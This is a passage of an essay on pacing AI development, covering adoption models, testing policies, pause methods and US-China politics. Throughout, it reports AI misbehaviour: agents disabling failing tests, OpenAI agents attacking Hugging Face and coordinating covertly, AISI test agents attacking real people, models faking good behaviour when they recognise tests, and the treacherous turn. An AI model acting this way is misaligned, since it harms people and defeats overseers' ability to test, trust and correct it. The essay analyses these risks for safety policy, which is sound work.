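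An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that organisations of every kind end up advancing AI and "giving more of oneself to it". Mowshowitz argues that AI companies have no workable plan for avoiding a handover if they build superintelligence, and that the only good alternative is not to build it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. These reports would be a version of the records that Arntzenius and McCarthy recommend, and would be more useful if they also included how long people would need to take the work back.

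### Is the gradual pace to blame?

A fast transition could end in just as much delegation as a slow one, so people giving up control by the end is not in itself an objection to going gradually. But a slow transition does make some handovers harder to reverse, because people retire and forget how to do the work. Suppose that, of the people who have left a job but could still return to it, half lose that ability every five years. Then 87% of those who left at the start could still return after a one-year transition, but only 6% could after a twenty-year one. On the other hand, the slower transition gives an organisation twenty years to notice the problem and keep training people. A fast transition might also produce AI that could prevent anyone from taking the work back, in which case their skills would not matter.

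Staged transitions have obvious stopping points, but a review at each stage helps only if the reviewers make the right comparison. The wearer of Quinn's device compares each setting only with the one just below it, which always favours moving up. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they ask only whether a new AI system leaves people about as much in control as the last one did. They also need to ask how much control people had before the first handover.

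## What staging teaches and when the lessons carry over

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that writes software. The agent sometimes disables a failing test instead of repairing the code, so its work looks finished when it isn't. This release will make the company's next agent safer only if four things happen. The fault must appear while the agent is still too weak to do serious damage. Somebody must notice it. Engineers must find a fix that also works on the next, more capable agent. And managers must act on what they have learned, even if that delays a product.

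Learning can fail at any of these steps. An agent may behave well until it is capable enough to gain from behaving badly. It may disable one test among thousands without anyone noticing. Engineers may train it to leave tests alone, but the next version may find a subtler way to make bad code pass. Or everyone may understand the problem but still release the next agent because a rival is about to release one.

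If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have, a fault has only a 41% chance of making the next system safer. If one step never succeeds, the chance is zero, however well the others work. In the earlier worked example, the rate of safety progress, k, depends on all four steps. With a hazard rate of 2% a year and a k of 0.15, the best wait was about three and a half years. If k is 41% of that value, or about 0.06, no wait is worthwhile.

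The three kinds of gradual transition help with different parts of this process, though none of them makes a fault appear early. Extra years give people more time to notice faults and act on them. Continuity makes the next system more like the last one, so a fix is more likely to keep working. Planned stages give people set occasions to look for faults and decide whether to go on.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

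Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have harmful uses in many industries. If it does, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is evidence that it isn't.

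In their example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at first, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point are stuck with it, and it does damage worth one to five times what they produce. Twenty quiet years lower the chance of a disaster to about 8%, and forty lower it to about 3%. The best plan is to begin very slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, their formula gives these shares of industries using the new one:

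| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries using the new technology |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% |

A technology that improves even faster should spread more slowly. At 3.8% a year, full adoption takes nearly 60 years instead of about 40. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that a short delay gives up little compared with the huge benefits that come later. This result holds only if a disaster would do a lot of damage.

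The case for delay depends on two other assumptions. The first is that some industries could not switch back after a disaster. If they all could, each could adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The second is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk.

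Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the extent of its use, so using AI at half its full scale gives a 50% chance of discovery, and using it at full scale reveals the harm for certain.

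Let b be the benefit of full use in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. If people can withdraw a harmful AI after the first period, full use is worth trying as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a δ of 0.9, this limit is 39%, compared with 25% without any learning. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is 35% should use AI fully for one period to find out whether it is harmful, even though they expect a loss in that period.

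The best amount of use in the first period changes greatly if withdrawal is impossible or people can learn in a laboratory. The last column below assumes that laboratory work has a 50% chance of finding any harm that exists during that period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, can withdraw | Learning from use, can't withdraw | Laboratory learning, can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
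| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

When people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, and can't withdraw it afterwards, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more cautious and may persuade a mild pessimist to try AI on a limited scale. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, people learn nothing more from early use, so waiting is more attractive.

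Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can survive and respond to. Laboratory tests may miss these harms because they depend on how people react. A school might find at first that AI makes students harder to assess and less motivated, then discover years later that it gives them useful personal teaching. But full use would reveal an AI takeover too late for people to respond, so the case for faster adoption doesn't extend to systems that could cause one. Gradual disempowerment falls in between, because it may become visible only with wide use, which may also make it hard to reverse.

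Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to other people, and increases in the technology's scale are irreversible. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping the scale at each date and adjusting later caps as evidence arrives. A company with private reasons to worry can still go more slowly than the cap allows. Unlike the alternatives that offer the same guarantee, this rule never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

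This is a good argument for making the pace depend on evidence, but it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and will see whatever evidence appears. It also doesn't show how high the cap should be, which depends on how much people expect to learn by waiting and how much by going further.

### A policy for repeated safety tests

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the pause between building AGI and launching it. In the version of his model with safety tests, nobody knows at the start of the pause how dangerous the system is. The chance that an immediate launch would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developers consider all seven equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%.

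Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time it has cut the remaining risk by another 20%, the developers run a test. The chance that the system fails equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. The developers revise their estimate after every result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. For the first two tests, this gives:

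| Stage | Estimated risk without tests | Estimated risk if the system passes every test | Estimated risk if it fails every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the first 20% cut | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second 20% cut | 32% | 13% | 56% |

The two columns for tests differ widely even though the developers have done the same amount of safety work. They might reasonably launch after two passes but should probably keep working after two failures, so no single launch date is right in both cases. Developers instead need a policy, which is a rule for whether to launch or wait given the date and the results so far. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of the process, with a decision roughly every 18 days.

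In most of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best policy leads to a short delay on average, partly because safety improves fastest at the start of the pause. Systems that begin fairly safe usually launch within a year or two, and dangerous ones launch later. Testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, compared with the best fixed pause for developers who are equally uncertain but run no tests.

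The overall gain is small in percentage terms, partly, Bostrom says, because the tests are infrequent and insensitive. A system with a 10% risk passes a test nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so it is hard to tell them apart with only a few tests. The tests are much better at identifying a system almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that real tests could be more useful than the modeled ones because they might also show researchers what to work on. Anyone who also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out, would demand stronger evidence before launching.

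A more serious limitation is that the model assumes no system can fake good behaviour on a test. Suppose the four most dangerous kinds of system could recognise a test and always behaved well in it. A pass on the first test would then leave the estimated risk at about 41%, slightly higher than the 40% without a test, because only the safer systems would ever fail. Developers could become overconfident if they treated the pass as good news.

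Bostrom also stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a company has already promised investors a launch date, even an excellent test may not affect its plans.

### What people learned from the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, The Decoder reported. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, so it was roughly the kind of early warning that supporters of a gradual transition hope for.

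The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents at first seemed to involve one or two agents. An independent review found that about 700 had taken part over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A company therefore needs to work out the scale of an incident as well as notice it. If it believed one agent had misbehaved, it might look for a fault in that agent and miss the danger of large groups of agents.

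METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the review. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on about a week of the agents' activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This was enough to correct the early account, but such a brief visit could easily miss other problems. METR has since urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

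The incident did influence at least one important decision-maker, Amodei, who gives it as one of two reasons for now wanting to pace AI development. The other is that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement. The agents in the incident had acted as a devoted group, sacrificing themselves for its success. Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

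Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models offer plenty to study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

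This argument supports slowing down late, and it partly undermines the case for a long transition that starts early. If studying the models of 2023 revealed so little about the dangers of 2026, studying the models of 2026 may reveal little about much stronger systems. Amodei would presumably answer that the important change has already happened, because models can now act, deceive and cheat. That is plausible for many faults, but there may be further changes of this kind.

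On 28 July, the security team at Britain's AISI detected unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

Part of the lesson was about the test, which had mistakes that are easy to correct. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, which it said had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

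The model's behaviour may be harder to correct. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on people through software they rely on).

Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning. Anthropic's training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behaved well for that reason.

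A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. Suppose an old model never suspects a test and attacks in 40 runs out of 100, while a new one attacks in only 10. If the new model recognises the test in 75 runs and behaves well in all of them, its 10 attacks come from the other 25. It still attacks in 40% of the runs it thinks are real, so it is no safer in real use. A model that recognises a test might instead attack more readily because it treats the target as imaginary, and the test would then exaggerate the danger.

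Researchers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI had found in other work that every model it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to. That finding doesn't establish that models make this distinction without being asked, or that making it changes what they do.

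The improvement also doesn't extend to all developers. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A stronger system can therefore behave worse than its predecessors even after similar incidents became public. OpenAI may not have had time to apply the lessons of July to this model, and too little time between systems is one way staging can fail.

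### Whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that even careful staging would fail at the most important point. They argue that developers can't learn how to control systems strong enough to take over the world by working with weaker ones, because a misaligned system may behave well only while its developers could still catch and retrain it. This is known as the treacherous turn. Developers would then get their first real test of the system's behaviour only when people might not survive a failure.

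Making the steps smaller doesn't remove this problem. On a hypothetical scale of AI capability from 1 to 100, a takeover becomes possible at 70. Developers move up one point at a time and find no serious fault in the first 69 systems. The next system is only slightly more capable, but is the first that could succeed if it turned against people. All the earlier evidence comes from systems that would have failed if they had tried. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when capability rises smoothly.

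A signed response to OpenAI, published by MIRI but representing only its author's views, adds that nobody knows where this threshold lies. OpenAI hopes to build AI that can help work out how to align superintelligence, but making AI capable enough for this work also brings it closer to being able to cause a catastrophe. The two levels of capability might be far apart or the same. The response argues that OpenAI's strategy is lethal if the company is wrong about them.

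Another part of the response is that today's methods may not keep working. OpenAI said in 2023 that its main alignment techniques depended on people supervising AI and would not scale to systems much smarter than their supervisors. For example, a person can check a one-page summary against the original, but may be unable to tell whether a huge, unfamiliar program contains a hidden flaw. A fix that relies on human judgement could then fail even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone.

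The main reply is that if progress is continuous, methods that worked on one system only have to work on a slightly stronger one, which developers can then use to help align the next. This is easier if checking safety research takes less skill than producing it, because people could then supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are. OpenAI gives some early examples. AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in AI-written summaries, and OpenAI used its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's alignment. It concedes that nobody has proved the approach will work for superintelligence.

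There may also be no sharp line at 70. A misaligned system could misjudge its chances and try to escape control too early, or act without considering whether anyone would catch it. With millions of copies running, even rare attempts would be visible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved badly when they were far too weak to take over, which is evidence that at least some faults appear early.

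But early failures mostly reveal systems that are careless or impatient. If developers correct every fault they can see, the remaining faults will tend to be hard to see. A system that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave would go uncorrected. The incidents of 2026 are therefore some evidence that developers can learn from weak systems, but they don't resolve the worry that a system might behave well only until it can win.

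Small gaps can also add up. If a safety method has a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation of AI to the next, it has only a 36% chance of lasting through twenty generations. This is a serious problem if the method fails without visible signs or the next generation arrives before the repair is ready, but not if developers notice each failure and repair it before going further. The reply from continuity therefore also depends on people continuing to detect faults and having enough time to correct them.

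Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much a plan can depend on this. In Gan's main scenario, developers promise to keep risk below a monthly limit. Without protection, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take at least 17 months even if a company used all its computing power for safety research, and the company has at most 30 months to finish development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

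Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that protects every later model, and notes that early research is worth less if its results lose value as models change. Suppose research has halved the danger from current models six times, to 1/64 of its original level. If a quarter of those halvings don't carry over to the final model, the danger falls only to about 1/23, nearly three times what the developers expected. Nobody has measured how much safety research it takes to halve the danger. Gan's percentages rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, so they show what developers would need to know, not how safe a real plan would be.

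Researchers could measure some of this by applying a safety method developed on one model, unchanged, to each of the next several models and recording how quickly it stops working. They could also train models to hide a harmful aim, then ask a separate team to find it using only methods developed on weaker models. If the methods became less effective slowly and predictably, continuity would be a good reason for confidence. If they worked well for several generations and then suddenly failed, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

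An even more relevant experiment would give a model what looked like a real chance to escape its developers' control, inside a secure simulation. Researchers could vary how likely escape seemed and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Bad behaviour that appeared only when success seemed likely would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised the simulation. Researchers would need a way to tell whether the model believed the situation was real, perhaps by studying its internal workings, and that method would have to keep working as models became more capable.

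## Ways of slowing AI and the risks each one shifts

Developers need time between one AI system and the next to find and repair faults, but competition leaves them little. Companies and governments can give them more, and most of their methods are forms of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows without halting it. Each method restricts one part of AI development, such as the release of a model or the supply of computing power, while other parts can continue at full speed.

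### Holding back a finished model

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, watches what happens and then widens access. The first users might be security researchers, who can repair flaws before criminals get the same tool. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had gone further by late November 2026 and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its systems for detecting misuse.

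Staged release slows public use of AI more than it slows AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that developers who stop releasing models but keep training them still learn how to build stronger ones. Safety researchers can study an unreleased model if its developer lets them, but society largely adapts to AI by using it.

A waiting period limits how a company uses its own new model. AI now helps build its successors, so a better model can speed up work on the next one as soon as it exists. Amodei wants the law to bar companies from using a significantly more capable model this way for an initial 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors.

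A 90-day wait delays the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime. If the new model makes research m times as fast, and the next one takes longer than the wait to build, then

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/m)

If a model speeds up research by half, a 90-day wait delays research by 30 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by about five days. If the model triples the speed of research, the 90-day wait delays it by 60 days. A waiting period therefore delays research little while AI contributes little to it, and more as AI takes over the work. The delays also add up from one model to the next.

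The AI Futures Project has estimated the total with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. Keeping to a 14-day wait throughout would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide ranges from the model, and nobody has measured the effect. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly better models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

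Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model probably slows AI by much less than that. (Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. The delay may have done more for security. Amodei said it helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

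### Limiting computing power or requiring approval

A cap on computing power for AI research limits how many chips a company may use for experiments and for running AIs that do research. The company can still use its other chips to serve customers. Lifland prefers such caps to rules that block models above some level of capability unless safety has kept up. Inspectors can count chips, whereas Lifland thinks judgements about a model's risk will inevitably be contested given the current science. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap would gradually restrict research less.

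Approval can instead depend on a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wants AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party to certify them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, notes that aviation regulators certify aeroplanes without building any. An AI regulator could similarly say "stop" or "go" without controlling the AI, and companies could keep competing.

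Amodei has moved towards this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The November essay proposes letting the government block internal training as well as public releases. Unlike a fixed delay, an approval system could let safe models go ahead quickly while dangerous ones waited. But the regulator would have to tell them apart, which is difficult if models behave better when they recognise a test.

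OpenAI's proposed shared limits would depend on how far AI exceeds human ability. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but objected to relying on the measure. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but reinforcement learning has taught one of them to run long projects alone. A limit on perplexity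 would treat them the same, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Shared limits might still work with a better measure, but nobody has yet proposed one that all the companies accept.

### Spending a lead or halting development

A company that is ahead can slow down alone and still stay in front. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is strong by then, the competitor may agree to stop too. But the size of the company's lead limits how long it can delay. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the usual gap between American laboratories at a few months at most, and their usual lead over China at no more than a year. A company could also slow down and accept falling behind. It could then put more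 of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but it would have no control over what the companies still racing built.

A national moratorium can last longer than any company's lead, since domestic competitors must stop too. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Companies might also try to leave the country. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules could quickly make American laboratories irrelevant, unless the rules applied worldwide or the government soon reversed them.

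An international agreement would bind the main rivals to the same rules. It could limit the pace of development, require approval for each new system or prohibit new frontier systems. Inspectors could check data centres and the supply of chips. A complete prohibition would avoid the military exemptions that a national moratorium might contain, but Bostrom worries that it could more easily become permanent, because development would not continue elsewhere.

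The table compares each method with a world in which developers go as fast as they can.

| Method | Exposure to danger | Proliferation | Racing | War | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Little change | Lower | Little change | Little change | Slower in society, not in laboratories |
| Waiting period | Longer by weeks or months | Little change | Lower if it binds all rivals | Little change | Slower in laboratories |
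| Cap on research computing | Longer | Higher if it exempts followers | Lower if it binds all rivals | Higher if it binds one country | Slower in laboratories |
| Approval by safety case | Longer while models wait | Higher if it exempts followers | Lower if it binds all rivals | Higher if it binds one country | Creates points at which to stop |
| Spending a lead | Longer by months | Higher | Higher once the lead is gone | Little change | Little change |
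| National moratorium | Longer, perhaps by years | Higher abroad | Lower at home, higher abroad | Higher if power shifts quickly | Continues with existing AI |
| International agreement | Longer, perhaps by many years | Lower if it limits chips | Lower while it holds | Lower if each side can check the other | Continues with existing AI |

Effective delays lengthen exposure because they postpone protective AI along with dangerous AI. Their effect on proliferation and racing depends mostly on who has to slow down. If the leader stops alone, followers can catch up, while a rule for everyone removes much of the reward for skipping precautions. A rule that binds only one of two rival countries makes war more likely by shifting the balance of power. An agreement would reduce such shifts, though an accusation of cheating could start a crisis.

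None of these methods does much about gradual disempowerment. During a moratorium on new models, businesses and governments could keep handing more work to the models they already have. Reviews of safety cases could slow this, but only if regulators also asked whether people could take the work back.

### When a pause ends in a sudden jump

A common objection to pausing is that it creates an overhang of unused computing power or ideas, which would allow a sudden jump in capability once the limit is lifted. AI Impacts argues that a cap on training causes such a jump only if developers can catch up to where they would otherwise have been and the cap either ends suddenly or is easy to evade.

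Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year, and a government freezes the permitted amount for three years. If it then repeals the cap overnight, a developer can attempt a run 27 times larger than the last one. If the government instead raises the cap ninefold each year, the cap takes another three years to catch up with the available computing power. Developers would advance at twice the usual rate over those years, rather than making the whole jump at once.

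AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, even if the pause is repealed suddenly. Engineers learn to manage huge training runs partly by managing smaller ones first. Stronger AI also brings in money, attracts researchers and speeds up the work needed to build the next system, and a pause interrupts all of this. Some ways of slowing AI create hardly any overhang. For instance, a policy that makes chips more expensive leaves developers with fewer chips to use when it ends.

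Whether developers can catch up after a pause also determines how much ground the leader loses. If a company stops for six months and then quickly returns to where it would have been, it keeps its lead but causes a jump in capabilities. If it resumes at its old rate, it avoids the jump but loses six months to its rivals. Critics therefore can't count both the full jump and the full six-month loss against the same pause.

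Risks could still build up under a research cap. A company may own far more chips than the cap lets it use for research, because it needs them to serve customers. If the cap ended, the company could move those chips to research within days. The same hardware could also run many copies of a finished system. A commenter on the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needed only about eight to run. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies.

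Some people have cited overhang as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible, so that spare chips never accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that an AI needing much of the world's computing power might soon invent algorithms that let a thousand better systems run on the same hardware. They add that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Their reply shows that racing doesn't reliably prevent sudden jumps in AI capability, but it gives no reason to think that suddenly lifting a long-standing cap would be safe.

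### How a pause can backfire

Overhang is one of fourteen ways that Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The campaign could do some of this harm even if it never led to a pause. If people ignore it and no catastrophe follows, they may dismiss later warnings. The campaign could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify their rivalry. Some supporters might turn to violence, and attitudes could become too polarised for sensible policy. AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers.

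Other risks come from a pause that is badly timed or doesn't work. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. Regulators may demand paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real risks. Development may continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If military projects are exempt, AI work may move into them, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

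Even a pause that everyone obeyed could go wrong. It might cause a recession and make people see politics as a fight over limited resources. It would prolong exposure to dangers that better AI could reduce, and the apparatus that enforced it could push society towards totalitarian rule. A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a person who means to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Leaders could likewise postpone AI year after year, or each new generation of healthy leaders could have its own reasons to wait.

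Bostrom gives no probabilities, and several of the dangers are unlikely to occur together. For example, a pause that developers can escape by moving abroad is unlikely to create a worldwide tyranny, because a pause strict enough to threaten that would leave them few places to go. The list is therefore more useful for comparing pause designs than for counting objections. Bostrom also notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

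### A late pause and the brakes it needs

Bostrom's alternative, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, while researchers study the real system. A short pause also needs much less bureaucracy than a long one and is less likely to become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

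Under this plan, developers would have to stop just when their AI is most valuable and their rivals are closest. Pausing deployment alone might not be enough, because a company could keep its new system from the public but use it to build a successor, and the dangerous part of the transition could continue out of sight. To prevent this, a late pause would need something like Amodei's waiting period. It would also need inspectors, agreed procedures and secure data centres, which governments could hardly set up in the few weeks after AGI appeared.

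Carlsmith's essay mainly defends preparing the means to restrain AI development, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", so that people can use them if stronger evidence shows that they must. Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time even if AI does most of it, and that anyone who accepts that some realistic futures require restraint, but opposes creating the means for it, in effect has no plan for surviving those futures.

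Carlsmith pictures restraint continuing at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause that solves the problem for good. Developers would need standards they could meet and a way to get the next step approved. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile in an ideal world. Each further year would have to cut the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to outweigh the other dangers of waiting, and the first years of extra research could easily do that. The same reasoning is an argument against demanding near-certainty before going on, because the dangers of waiting continue while the gains from research shrink.

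Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power in whoever enforced it, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith accepts that new evidence could show these dangers are too great to justify restraint, even while a serious risk of misalignment remained. The argument for restraint therefore supports creating the option to slow down more strongly than using it at any particular time. It also gives weaker support to an enforcement system that would be dangerous merely by existing, such as worldwide surveillance of researchers.

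### Who should set the pace?

Amodei's two essays combine several of these methods. The September essay set out three steps. AI companies would bring in outside evaluators with employee-like access, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The November essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a ban on training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their capability.

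*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that AI companies should not police themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thought it would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's own staff earn may soon apply for a job there. Karpf expected the evaluators to be more like the auditors who failed to restrain the energy company Enron.

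The November essay partly answers this criticism by calling for mandatory outside testing and government power to block models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks that when Anthropic races to the frontier to set a good example, it also makes others race. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's measures are voluntary, and Amodei describes them as experiments.

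Companies could coordinate without waiting for a law. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, while governments pursued their own measures. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of this difficulty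 because companies could comply without making an agreement with their competitors.

The American government had little enthusiasm for such a rule. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Trump played down calls to intervene, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". John Strand, who owns a security company, said in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that restrictions by individual companies or countries would be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main laboratories joined the same talks.

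Chinese officials distrusted the plan for a different reason. Amodei had asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) connects these demands with China's hostile response. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

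Both halves of Amodei's plan make sense from an American point of view, since a larger lead over China gives American companies more time to be careful. To a Chinese official, they look like a request to cooperate in staying behind. The two governments have still made some progress, and in his November essay Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

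### Could the United States and China slow down together?

Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

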